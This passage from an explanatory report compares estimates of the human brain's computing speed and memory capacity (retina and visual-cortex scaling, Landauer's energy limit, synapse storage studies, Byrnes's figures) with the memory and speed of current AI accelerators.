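A more recent approach is to train a neural network to predict the spikes that ganglion cells produce in response to natural images. Carlsmith looked at two such networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used recordings from salamanders, and their network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOPs to predict one cell's output for one second. Most of that computation processes the image, so predicting many cells at once takes little more. If 2,500 cells share the network, it uses about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells. Batty and colleagues (2017) used recordings from primates, and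 Carlsmith estimates that their network uses about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 for the whole retina. Scaling these figures up to the brain with the same range of factors gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

These networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation per ganglion cell as Moravec allowed. Part of the gap arises because the networks have to reproduce the spikes of individual cells, while Moravec counted only the work of extracting edges and motion. His brain estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he said is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of neurons do together, and he acknowledged in *ripples and puddles* that representing each neuron separately would take more computation, "maybe a lot".

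A machine that only has to do the brain's tasks may not need to copy every spike. Carlsmith doubts that including the functions Moravec left out could increase the required computation by a factor of 10,000 or more. He points out that the salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process black-and-white patches of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier can process ten colour images per second, each with 60 times as many input values, using half as many FLOP/s. But the retina networks could also be too small, because their developers tested them on a narrow set of images and left out the retina's adjustment to changing light.

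An average piece of brain may also do more or less computing than a piece of retina the same size. Scaling up from the retina could give too low a figure, because the retina has fewer connections and less feedback than the cortex and probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain. Moravec argued that the figure could instead be too high, because vision matters so much to survival that the retina may have evolved to do more computation than most neural tissue of the same size.

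### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Another functional estimate treats image classifiers as doing part of the work of the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. There is some evidence that the two do similar things. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained only to classify images to predict how neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex respond to natural pictures. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation that a model could explain, more than those of earlier models.

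Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that needs about 10^9 FLOPs per image. Given five guesses, it names the main object in a standard set of photographs about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then needs two more numbers. One is how much bigger the classifier would have to be to match human recognition in full, and the other is what share of the brain's capacity goes into the same task:

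brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × increase in size ÷ share of the brain

He tries three combinations:

- Low: 10 times the size and 0.1% to 1% of the brain, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s
- Middle: 100 times the size and 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^15 to 10^16
- High: 1,000 times the size and 0.003% to 0.03% of the brain, which gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17

Both numbers are largely guesses. The factor of 10 roughly reflects that the eye sends the brain more data than a typical classifier receives. The factor of 100 comes from a larger classifier that coped better with unfamiliar photographs, on which ordinary classifiers' performance had dropped by 40% to 45%. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000. A program that locates several objects in an image, instead of just labelling it, needed about 300 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2, so using it instead would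 raise all three results by the same factor.

The brain's share is even harder to estimate, because V1 does more than process images. In mice, its activity also depends on how the animal is moving and where it believes it is in a virtual maze. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkeys, and the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. Carlsmith worries that the question may not even make sense, and compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" It isn't clear what even a cautious answer, such as "at least a millionth", would mean.

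He still takes the result as weak evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s is not far too low. To get an estimate well above that, he has to assume both that a classifier's job occupies only about 1% of V1 and that the classifier uses only about a thousandth of the FLOP/s the job requires.

Other writers have applied the same method to other tasks. Kurzweil started from a program by Lloyd Watts that works out where sounds come from, using about 10^11 calculations per second. He assumed that this job takes up 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. Eric Drexler got about 10^12 from speech recognition and 10^13 from machine translation. According to AI Impacts, he concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Carlsmith did not check these figures.

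All of these estimates are biased towards low numbers, because they can only be based on tasks that machines already do well, and engineers probably solved the tasks that need little computation first. Language models can do a much wider range of human work, so they should now be a better test than any of these programs.

### A ceiling from the brain's energy supply

The limit method relies on a result from physics called Landauer's principle. A computer erases a bit when it resets or overwrites it in such a way that nobody could work out from the result whether it used to be a 0 or a 1. Two possible states of the machine have then become one, which lowers its entropy, roughly the number of ways its parts could be arranged. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the machine has to release some heat into its surroundings. The minimum is:

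energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The brain operates at about 310 kelvin, so erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second (20 divided by 3 × 10^-21).

Turning bits into FLOPs requires another assumption, about how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. If the brain worked this way, it could do at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. Digital multiplier circuits also erase intermediate results, about 500 bits in all for an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

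But to use 7 × 10^21 as a ceiling, Carlsmith has to assume that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that step. Neither assumption follows from physics. In principle, a computer can do any calculation with hardly any erasure, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Factorising the product of two primes, for example, loses no information, because each product has only one pair of factors. But finding the factors of one such number, about 800 bits long, took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core.

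The better argument is that the brain's parts waste far too much energy to be computing in this way. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, the product in Landauer's formula. Brain cells get their energy from ATP molecules, which release about 25 kT each, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of them per second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP, which would put the limit below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought some processes in the brain might come close to this kind of efficiency.

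Even if the assumptions hold, the result is only an upper limit, because it describes a perfectly efficient machine. The same calculation for a V100, which uses 300 watts, gives about 10^23 erased bits per second, which overestimates the chip's speed by a factor of a billion. Nobody knows how far below its limit the brain operates.

The ceiling is still useful for judging the highest estimates, which are 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s for detailed brain emulation. Both figures are above the ceiling, so if Carlsmith's assumptions are right, a machine does not need that much detail to do the brain's tasks.

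### Comparing communication instead of arithmetic

A computer wastes resources if its capacity for arithmetic is out of balance with its capacity for communication. If evolution balanced the two sensibly in the brain, the amount of communication in the brain might indicate how much computation it does.

AI Impacts measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer benchmark. The benchmark gives a computer a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges, and measures how quickly it can search outwards from one point to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. AI Impacts treats neurons as the points, synapses as the edges, and each spike that reaches a synapse as one traversal, and estimates the brain's rate at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

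It then compared TEPS with FLOP/s on eight supercomputers. The median machine managed 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOPs per edge. Applying that ratio to the brain gives:

- Low: 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS × 530 = about 10^16 FLOP/s
- High: 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS × 530 = about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

This estimate is not fully independent of the synapse count, because a traversed edge in the brain is a synaptic event, so AI Impacts is again multiplying synaptic events by a number of FLOPs per event. Carlsmith chose 1 to 100 FLOPs by considering what a synapse does, while AI Impacts' figure of 530 comes from the design of eight supercomputers. AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether the brain is likely to have a similar ratio of FLOPs to traversed edges.

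Christiano compared how fast the brain and a V100 chip move data, a comparison that Carlsmith reports but did not check. He estimated that each spike carries about 10 bits, so neurons send about 10^11 bytes per second to nearby neurons and about 10^9 bytes per second across the brain. A V100 moves about 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. Since the chip communicates at least ten times as fast as the brain on both measures, it may also compute at least as fast, which would put the brain at or below the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

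Comparing memory gives a very different answer. A V100 holds about 3 × 10^10 bytes. If each of the brain's synapses stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips. Assuming that the brain also matches that many chips in arithmetic would raise the estimate to between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The brain and the GPU have resources in such different proportions that matching them on one tells us little about the others.

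### How the estimates compare

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting synapses and spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 | Unknown number of FLOPs per synaptic event |
| Retina, using robot vision programs | 10^12 to 10^15 | Leaves out much of what the retina does |
| Retina, using networks that predict spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | The networks may be much larger than necessary |
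| Visual cortex, using image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Guesses the share of the brain involved |
| Speech, translation and locating sounds | 10^12 to 10^14 | Guesses the share of the brain involved |
| Energy limit | No more than 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | Assumes that one FLOP can replace each step that erases a bit |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | 10^14 or less | Ignores differences in memory and energy use |
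| Communication, using TEPS | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Takes its FLOPs per event from supercomputers |

Apart from the energy limit and the networks that predict the retina's spikes, these estimates all fall between about 10^12 and 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They agree only loosely, since the highest is 300,000 times the lowest and several of the ranges don't overlap. The agreement is still informative because the functional estimates don't depend on how synapses or dendrites work. If the estimate from counting synapses were too low by a factor of a million, it would be surprising for programs that recognise images or speech to need so little computation.

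Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These are his personal judgements after weighing the evidence, not calculations from a formula.

He gives more detailed probabilities for a narrower question, which is how many FLOP/s it would take to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain:

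- Less than 10^13: about 15%
- 10^13 to 10^15: about 30%
- 10^15 to 10^17: about 30%
- 10^17 to 10^21: about 20%
- More than 10^21: about 5%

There is a roughly even chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for this kind of model, and a 75% chance that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. A system that doesn't have to resemble the brain could need less.

### What the experts disputed

The experts Carlsmith interviewed disagreed most about how much computation happens inside a neuron. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas thought that processing in the dendrites could conceivably make a neuron do 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as one that simply adds up its inputs. Kording's suggestion that learning adjusts ion channels also points to high numbers. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, leaned toward lower ones, because so many of the brain's noisy neurons do the same job.

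Experts drew opposite conclusions from evolution. Two of them, one a physicist, thought neurons probably do fairly simple things, because the first neurons must have been simple and human neurons still look much like those of very simple animals. Erik De Schutter replied that evolution works by adding complexity, and that there are good reasons for the complexity biologists find.

Some of the experts questioned whether there is one right answer. Rosa Cao and Chris Eliasmith both said that no single description of the brain's computations is privileged over the others.

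Carlsmith warns that his experts were not a representative sample. He chose people with relevant expertise, some recommended by others he had interviewed, and could include only those willing to talk. He thinks this selection probably favoured people who expect lower requirements. Someone who considers the brain too poorly understood for such estimates may well have declined. Many of the arguments for low numbers also came from Amodei and Christiano, both technical advisers to the foundation that published the report. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, not neuroscience, and he recommends a more systematic survey of expert opinion.

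Carlsmith's report still gives the 2020 figures, under an editor's note that some of its content may be outdated. Byrnes updated his essay in December 2025, but his lower figure comes mainly from interpreting the same biology differently. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for putting a 20% probability on the range from 10^17 to 10^21 was that researchers had needed large networks to imitate single neurons. Spieler and colleagues have since built a much smaller network that does this, which weakens that reason and should shift some of the 20% towards lower numbers.

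## How much memory does a human brain hold?

Estimates of the brain's memory vary even more than most estimates of its speed. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that an adult has learned about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. A popular figure for the brain's capacity, 2.5 petabytes (2.5 million gigabytes), is 20 million times as large.

These numbers measure different things. Capacity is the storage that the synapses could provide, and learned information may fill only a small part of it. A computer might need a different amount of memory from either to run the brain's circuits at the brain's speed. If a circuit uses the same piece of information in a thousand places at once, the computer may need a thousand copies of it, or extra time to share one copy.

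### How much could the synapses store?

The number of bits a synapse can store depends on how many different strengths it can reliably have. A synapse that could only be weak or strong would store one bit. One with 26 distinguishable strengths could store 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) arrived at the figure of 26 by working out how precisely a rat's brain sets the size of its synapses.

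The researchers used the size of a dendritic spine's head as a stand-in for the strength of its synapse, because a synapse on a larger head usually has more receptors and is more likely to release neurotransmitter. They studied electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, from three adult rats. In one block of tissue, 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, they reconstructed every cell and measured the 287 spines that lay completely inside the block.

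Sometimes one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes and connect to the same neuron, so they share the same history of activity. If experience determines their size, they should match, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is. The researchers found 17 such pairs, ten in the block and seven in the other two animals. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was only 8.3% of their mean. When an axon contacted two different dendrites, its synapses were no more alike than randomly chosen pairs.

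The number of distinguishable sizes follows from that precision:

- The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
- Two sizes count as distinguishable if an observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception. This requires steps of about 17%.
- The number of such steps in a factor of 60 is log(60) ÷ log(1.17), or about 26.

A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

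Bartol and colleagues present 4.7 bits as a minimum, since measurement errors would make the paired synapses look less alike than they are. But the estimate could also be too high. A synapse with 26 possible sizes stores 4.7 bits only if all the sizes are equally common, and small spines were far more common than large ones. Paired synapses may also match more closely in size than in strength. An earlier study in the neocortex found that paired synapses had similar release probabilities, but these varied about ten times as much as the sizes did. With 83% variability instead of 8.3%, the same formula would give about four strengths, or 2 bits.

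The total is not very sensitive to the number of strengths a synapse can have, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of that number. 10^14 synapses could store about 60 terabytes at 4.7 bits each, or 25 terabytes at 2 bits each. A bigger worry is that the estimate extrapolates from 17 pairs of spines in one region of the rat brain to the entire human brain. Paired spines were also similar in size in a reconstruction of mouse cortex, which is some evidence that the result holds elsewhere.

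News reports gave a much larger total. In the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*, Terry Sejnowski, one of the study's senior authors, said the new measurements raised conservative estimates tenfold, to "at least a petabyte". At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte requires 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, which is above even the top of the usual range. The tenfold increase is also doubtful. According to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, the older model used for comparison had three synapse sizes. Going from three sizes to 26 is about a ninefold increase in sizes, but it only triples the storage per synapse, from 1.6 bits to 4.7.

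#### Synapses that often fail

A synapse's strength may be precise, but a single spike reveals very little about it, because many spikes release no neurotransmitter at all. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out this randomness:

number of spikes = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²)

Here p is the chance that a spike releases neurotransmitter. If p is 0.5, it takes about 145 spikes. If p is 0.1, it takes about 1,300, which is 22 minutes at one spike per second. At 0.16 spikes per second, Lennie's estimated average for the cortex, those 1,300 spikes would take more than two hours.

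The researchers used this calculation to explain how paired synapses end up so similar. They suggest that chemical processes inside the spine average its activity over minutes or hours before its size changes. But the same randomness makes the stored strength hard to read quickly. A person answers a question in seconds, which is too little time for the brain to determine each synapse's exact strength. The brain could average over many synapses at once, but then those synapses together represent one quantity, and the useful information per synapse is lower than 4.7 bits.

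#### Which cells connect

The brain could also store information in its wiring. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats this separately from synaptic strength. If a new synapse can form on any of N targets, the choice of target can store up to log2(N) bits. A choice among all 86 billion neurons could store 36 bits, but an axon can reach only a small fraction of them. With 10,000 candidates, the choice could store about 13 bits, almost three times as much as the synapse's strength.

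Counting both wiring and synaptic strength therefore gives at most 18 to 41 bits per synapse, or about 225 to 510 terabytes for 10^14 synapses. These limits assume an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse directly. A real network has to retrieve its memories through spikes, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity* argues that only the information it can store and safely retrieve this way should count.

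It is also unclear how much of the wiring comes from learning. The study of adult mice mentioned earlier found that few spines appeared or disappeared over two weeks. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* gives much higher turnover rates from other measurements in rodents, up to 15% per day in sensory cortex and 5% per day in motor cortex. Rapid turnover gives the brain more chances to store information in its connections, but it also means that many synapses don't last long enough to hold a memory for years.

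A computer that copies the brain's circuits has to store all the wiring, whether or not it was learned. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) shows that the amount of storage needed depends on which details are included. The simplest model lists only which neurons, and which of their terminals, each synapse connects. A second model adds the terminals' positions, and a third also adds their sizes.

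### Where does 2.5 petabytes come from?

The estimate of around 2.5 petabytes seems to have spread from *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?*, the psychologist Paul Reber's 2010 answer to a magazine reader's question. Reber wrote that the brain has about one billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or a trillion connections in total. He said the brain would hold only a few gigabytes if each neuron stored a single memory. But neurons combine so that each one helps with many memories, he wrote, "exponentially increasing" the capacity to around 2.5 petabytes, enough for three million hours of television.

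Reber shows no calculation that leads from a trillion connections to 2.5 petabytes, which would require each connection to store 20,000 bits. His starting point is also far too low, because the brain has about 86 billion neurons. But even with 10^14 synapses, 2.5 petabytes would require 200 bits per synapse, more than 40 times what Bartol and colleagues estimated.

Storing memories in overlapping combinations of neurons uses the available storage but doesn't add to it. A set of n switches stores only n bits, even though its number of possible settings, 2^n, grows exponentially with n.

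The 2.5-petabyte figure is therefore not a usable estimate, although a generous count of synapses and wiring can come within about a factor of five of it. Reber cautioned that the exact capacity is hard to calculate, partly because nobody knows how to measure the size of a memory. His main point was that people needn't worry about running out of space.

### How much does a person learn?

Landauer estimated how much people remember from their performance on memory tests, rather than by counting synapses. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, compares this approach to measuring a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. Landauer analysed his own and other people's experiments in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests, such as multiple-choice questions,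 that could detect even a vague memory. In many experiments, a second group took the test without having seen or heard the material, which showed how many answers people could get right by guessing.

The difference between the groups gives the number of bits remembered, and dividing it by the study time gives a rate. The rate was about two bits per second for every kind of material. Sixteen waking hours a day for 70 years at that rate would give about 3 × 10^9 bits, or 370 megabytes. People later forget some of this, and Landauer also used measured rates of loss from long-term memory. His estimates were around 10^9 bits.

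Landauer checked this against what people know and can recognise. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one such calculation, which assumes that the brain gives every picture it sees a random code and recognises a picture when its code is already in memory. If the codes are too short, new pictures will often match old ones by accident, so Landauer could estimate how long the codes must be from the number of mistakes people make. He estimated 10 to 14 bits per item, and a later large experiment by Brady and colleagues gave 13.8. For vocabulary, Landauer estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each.

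The method probably underestimates the total. Fourteen bits are enough to tell one picture from about 16,000 others, but not to describe what is in it, and people can often describe pictures they remember. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. The estimate also leaves out what the visual system learned in childhood that lets people make sense of pictures. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, and Landauer has replied to a published critique of it.

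Mollica and Piantadosi used a similar approach for language alone. They estimated how many bits it would take to pick out what an English speaker knows from the plausible alternatives. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it for the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms, with 300 dimensions of meaning each and 1 bit per dimension. The sounds of the words take another 400,000 bits and grammar only about 700. Their upper limit for the total is 41 million bits, or 5 megabytes. These estimates cover knowledge of the language itself, not the facts people use it to talk about.

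### Byrnes's 10 gigabytes

Byrnes reaches a much higher figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* by comparing the brain to a language model. He starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, which has 175 billion weights:

- Engineers could probably compress GPT-3 to about 100 gigabytes with little loss.
- It contains perhaps 100 times as much information about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any one person knows. A person's share is therefore about 1 gigabyte, or 10^10 bits.
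- At least 10% of the cortex mainly stores this kind of information.
- The whole cortex therefore stores about 10 gigabytes or less.

As a check, he spreads the ten gigabytes over 25 years, which gives 100 bits per second, day and night. That is 50 times Landauer's rate, and he thinks it is too high if anything.

All of these steps are guesses, and the factor of 100 is the least certain. A reader objected that the argument is circular because it depends on a 2022 language model already storing everything needed for human-level language. Byrnes replies by asking what information is missing. He notes that programs can recognise speech, segment images and control robots at least decently, and he believes engineers could compress each to less than a gigabyte. His question is fair, but "at least decently" is well short of what people can do, and nobody knows how much more information it would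 take to match them.

If he is right, 10^14 synapses store only about 10^11 bits, a thousandth of a bit each. He gives several reasons why the brain might be so wasteful. One is that the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each small part of the visual field, while an image-recognition program can reuse the same weights across the image. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, so this can't account for much of the waste. A more general reason is that synapses calculate as well as store. If the brain uses one fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses. The brain also has to keep working when synapses fail and neurons die.

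#### The man who memorised books

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek, an American savant, had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and could also recall telephone books. Byrnes estimated that the text of the books would take about 3 gigabytes if the brain compressed it efficiently. It would take more if Peek remembered how the pages looked, or if his brain stored the text less efficiently.

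Three gigabytes is within the original limit, so the new limit is mostly a safety margin. But three gigabytes for books alone is about 24 times Landauer's estimate for an ordinary adult. If the reports about Peek are accurate, a human brain can hold much more than most people learn. A machine may not need that much, since most people do their jobs without memorising telephone books. The reader who brought up Peek also noted that he was slow to draw connections between the things he had read.

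#### Spare capacity

Byrnes also admitted that he had confused useful information with capacity. A model with 100 billion weights trained on a single word of text has a huge capacity but almost no useful information. He came to think that spare capacity is important for learning. The brain may keep track of an enormous number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, and slowly collect evidence on each until a few prove worth believing. This would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

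In 1986, Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more hardware capacity than they need for storage. If the synapses can store 60 terabytes, they can hold nearly 500,000 times his estimate of 10^9 bits.

Byrnes did not change his conclusions about hardware. He guesses that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve updating these unlikely ideas, so the machine could do the other 99% of its work from a much smaller, compressed store. But he also considers continuous learning essential for a human-level system. By his account, the machine might therefore have to keep the large store, even if it seldom reads it.

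### Do language models store as much per weight?

Engineers can measure the capacity of a language model directly, which nobody can do with a brain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of GPT-type models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. To measure capacity, they used random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. As they gave a model more data, the amount it memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

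Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that used made-up facts instead of random data and found about 2 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on very small models, the smallest of which stored only about 5,000 bits, and found 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of weights that engineers add to a finished model to teach it something new. It reports 2 bits per weight for an adapter on one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this may be an underestimate because the training was short.

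These figures measure something different from the 4.7 bits per synapse, though the numbers are close. The 4.7 bits describe how many strengths a synapse can have, and the equivalent for a language model is the precision of its weights, often 16 bits. Morris and colleagues measured how much information can be retrieved from a model and found much less than its weights could hold at 16 bits each. If the same is true of the brain, its retrievable information is less than 4.7 bits per synapse. At 0.8 to 3.6 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses would hold 10 to 45 terabytes.

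At the measured 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-3 could hold about 44 to 79 gigabytes, not far from Byrnes's guess of 100 gigabytes after compression. His claim that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person remains untested. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model would need about 280 million weights to hold Landauer's 10^9 bits and 220 billion to hold Byrnes's 100 gigabytes, both far fewer than the 10^14 weights of a brain-scale model.

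### Would a compressed brain run more slowly?

Even if a person's knowledge fits in 10 gigabytes, a computer may not be able to think with it in that form. Jacob Cannell, who has written his own estimates of the hardware human-level AI needs, raised this objection after reading a draft of Byrnes's essay. As Byrnes summarises it, memory and computation trade off, so compressing the brain's memory would require many more operations.

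A commenter on the essay illustrates the trade-off with three-dimensional scenes. A program can store a scene in a small neural network, but then it has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. It can instead store the scene in a large table or tree, which takes much more space but lets it look up a point in a few steps. The commenter argues that the brain is like the table because it has a huge number of synapses and uses few of them at a time, while a language model like GPT-3 has fewer weights and uses all of them for every token.

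Izhikevich's brain simulation saved memory by regenerating the brain's anatomy instead of storing it, which took more computation. Mixture-of-experts language models do the opposite, storing many weights but using only a small part of them for each token.

The objection also applies to memory bandwidth. If the circuit has 10^14 synaptic events per second and the computer fetches one byte for each, the computer needs a bandwidth of 10^14 bytes per second. That is about 100 times the bandwidth of the gaming GPU that Byrnes thinks could run a human-level system. Compressing the information doesn't help if the computer has to unpack it into the full circuit before using it.

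Byrnes replies that if the brain used extra memory to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He estimates the opposite:

- GPT-3: about 3 × 10^11 FLOPs to process one token and calculate how to adjust its weights
- Brain: 10^14 FLOP/s × 10% of the cortex × 0.3 seconds for one thought = 3 × 10^12 FLOPs

By this count, GPT-3 uses a tenth as much computation as the brain for roughly the same amount of thinking. The commenter disputed both numbers, putting GPT-3 at about 8 × 10^11 FLOPs and suggesting that the brain might use only 10^13 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^11 FLOPs per thought. The brain would then be slightly more efficient. He also argued that the brain's larger circuit has another advantage, since it learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the data or less. Byrnes agreed that this would be a coherent argument for a large circuit but thinks it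 is mostly wrong.

This exchange can't settle the question, because estimates of the brain's speed range over a factor of 10,000 and nobody has shown that one human thought is equivalent to one GPT-3 token. A tenfold difference in either direction therefore means little. Cannell is right that smaller storage often requires more computation, but not always. Reducing a language model's weights from 16 bits to 4 saves memory and also makes the model run faster when bandwidth is the limit. But that shrinks the weights only by a factor of four, and getting from 60 terabytes to 10 gigabytes takes a factor of 6,000.

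Cannell also doubted that GPT-3 could hold 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, given that people are more capable. Byrnes answered that people's advantage is in figuring out how to do things they haven't learned, which he thinks depends on how the brain learns and not on how much it has stored.

### Which figure applies to a machine?

The right figure depends on how closely the machine copies the brain. If it runs the same circuit, with one stored number for each synapse, the number of synapses determines how much memory it needs, however little the person has learned. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take 100 terabytes. Packing each weight into 4.7 bits would reduce this to about 60 terabytes.

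Either total could be too low, because it covers only the strengths of the synapses. If the computer also stores a 36-bit address for each synapse, the one-byte total rises to about 550 terabytes. The computer could avoid addresses by storing a complete grid of possible connections, with zeros where there is no synapse. But the commenter estimates that at least nine-tenths of the grid would be empty even within local areas of the cortex, so the grid would take up about a petabyte. Learning could require still more memory, since a computer running Benna and Fusi's model would have to store several variables for each synapse.

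If programmers instead find a different way to do what the brain does, the machine's memory could be much closer to the amount of information a person has learned. Byrnes's estimate of 10 to 100 gigabytes is for such a machine. Landauer's 125 megabytes is still too low, because it leaves out skills and perception. The machine also needs memory for what it is currently thinking about. Byrnes expects this to be small, but storing one byte for each of the roughly 20 billion neurons in the neocortex would take 20 gigabytes, twice his original limit of 10. To stay within that limit, the program could not track individual neurons.

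A machine that learns on the job as a person does could fall anywhere between these cases. It might run from a compressed store of 100 gigabytes and keep its spare capacity in cheaper, slower memory, but only if Byrnes is right that it would seldom need that capacity. If it has to read or update most of its synapses every second, it needs tens of terabytes or more of fast memory, even if it has stored little knowledge.

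## How much memory do accelerators have, and is the gap closing?

A machine that ran the brain's circuit with one byte per synapse would need about 100 terabytes of memory, while Byrnes's upper limit for a more compact design is 100 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The main accelerators that NVIDIA, AMD and Google offer in late 2026 hold 206 to 432 gigabytes. On NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, arithmetic speed has grown even more than memory, so their newest chips have less memory per 8-bit FLOP/s than the H100.

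### Specifications from the H100 to Rubin

Manufacturers often quote speeds that assume sparsity. If half of a model's weights are zeros in a regular pattern, some chips can skip them, which doubles the nominal speed. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a footnote that the speed without sparsity is half that. The table gives dense speeds, which don't assume this shortcut.

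| Accelerator | Dense 8-bit FLOP/s | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Bytes per FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.000040 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.000071 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 5.0 × 10^15 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.000038 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 5.0 × 10^15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.000058 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 17.5 × 10^15 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 0.000016 |
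| AMD MI355X | 5.0 × 10^15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.000057 |
| AMD MI455X | 20.1 × 10^15 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 0.000021 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU7x) | 4.6 × 10^15 | 206 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 0.000045 |

The figures for Rubin come from NVIDIA, those for the MI455X from AMD, and those for Ironwood from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The H200 figures and the dense 8-bit speeds of both Blackwell chips come from a comparison by the hardware news site Wccftech. AMD doesn't label its MI455X speed as dense, but that speed is four times the dense speed that HMC-Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs* gives for the previous model.

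NVIDIA describes its Rubin systems as in full production. AMD expected volume deployments of the MI455X in the second half of 2026. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists Google's eighth generation of TPUs as "coming soon".

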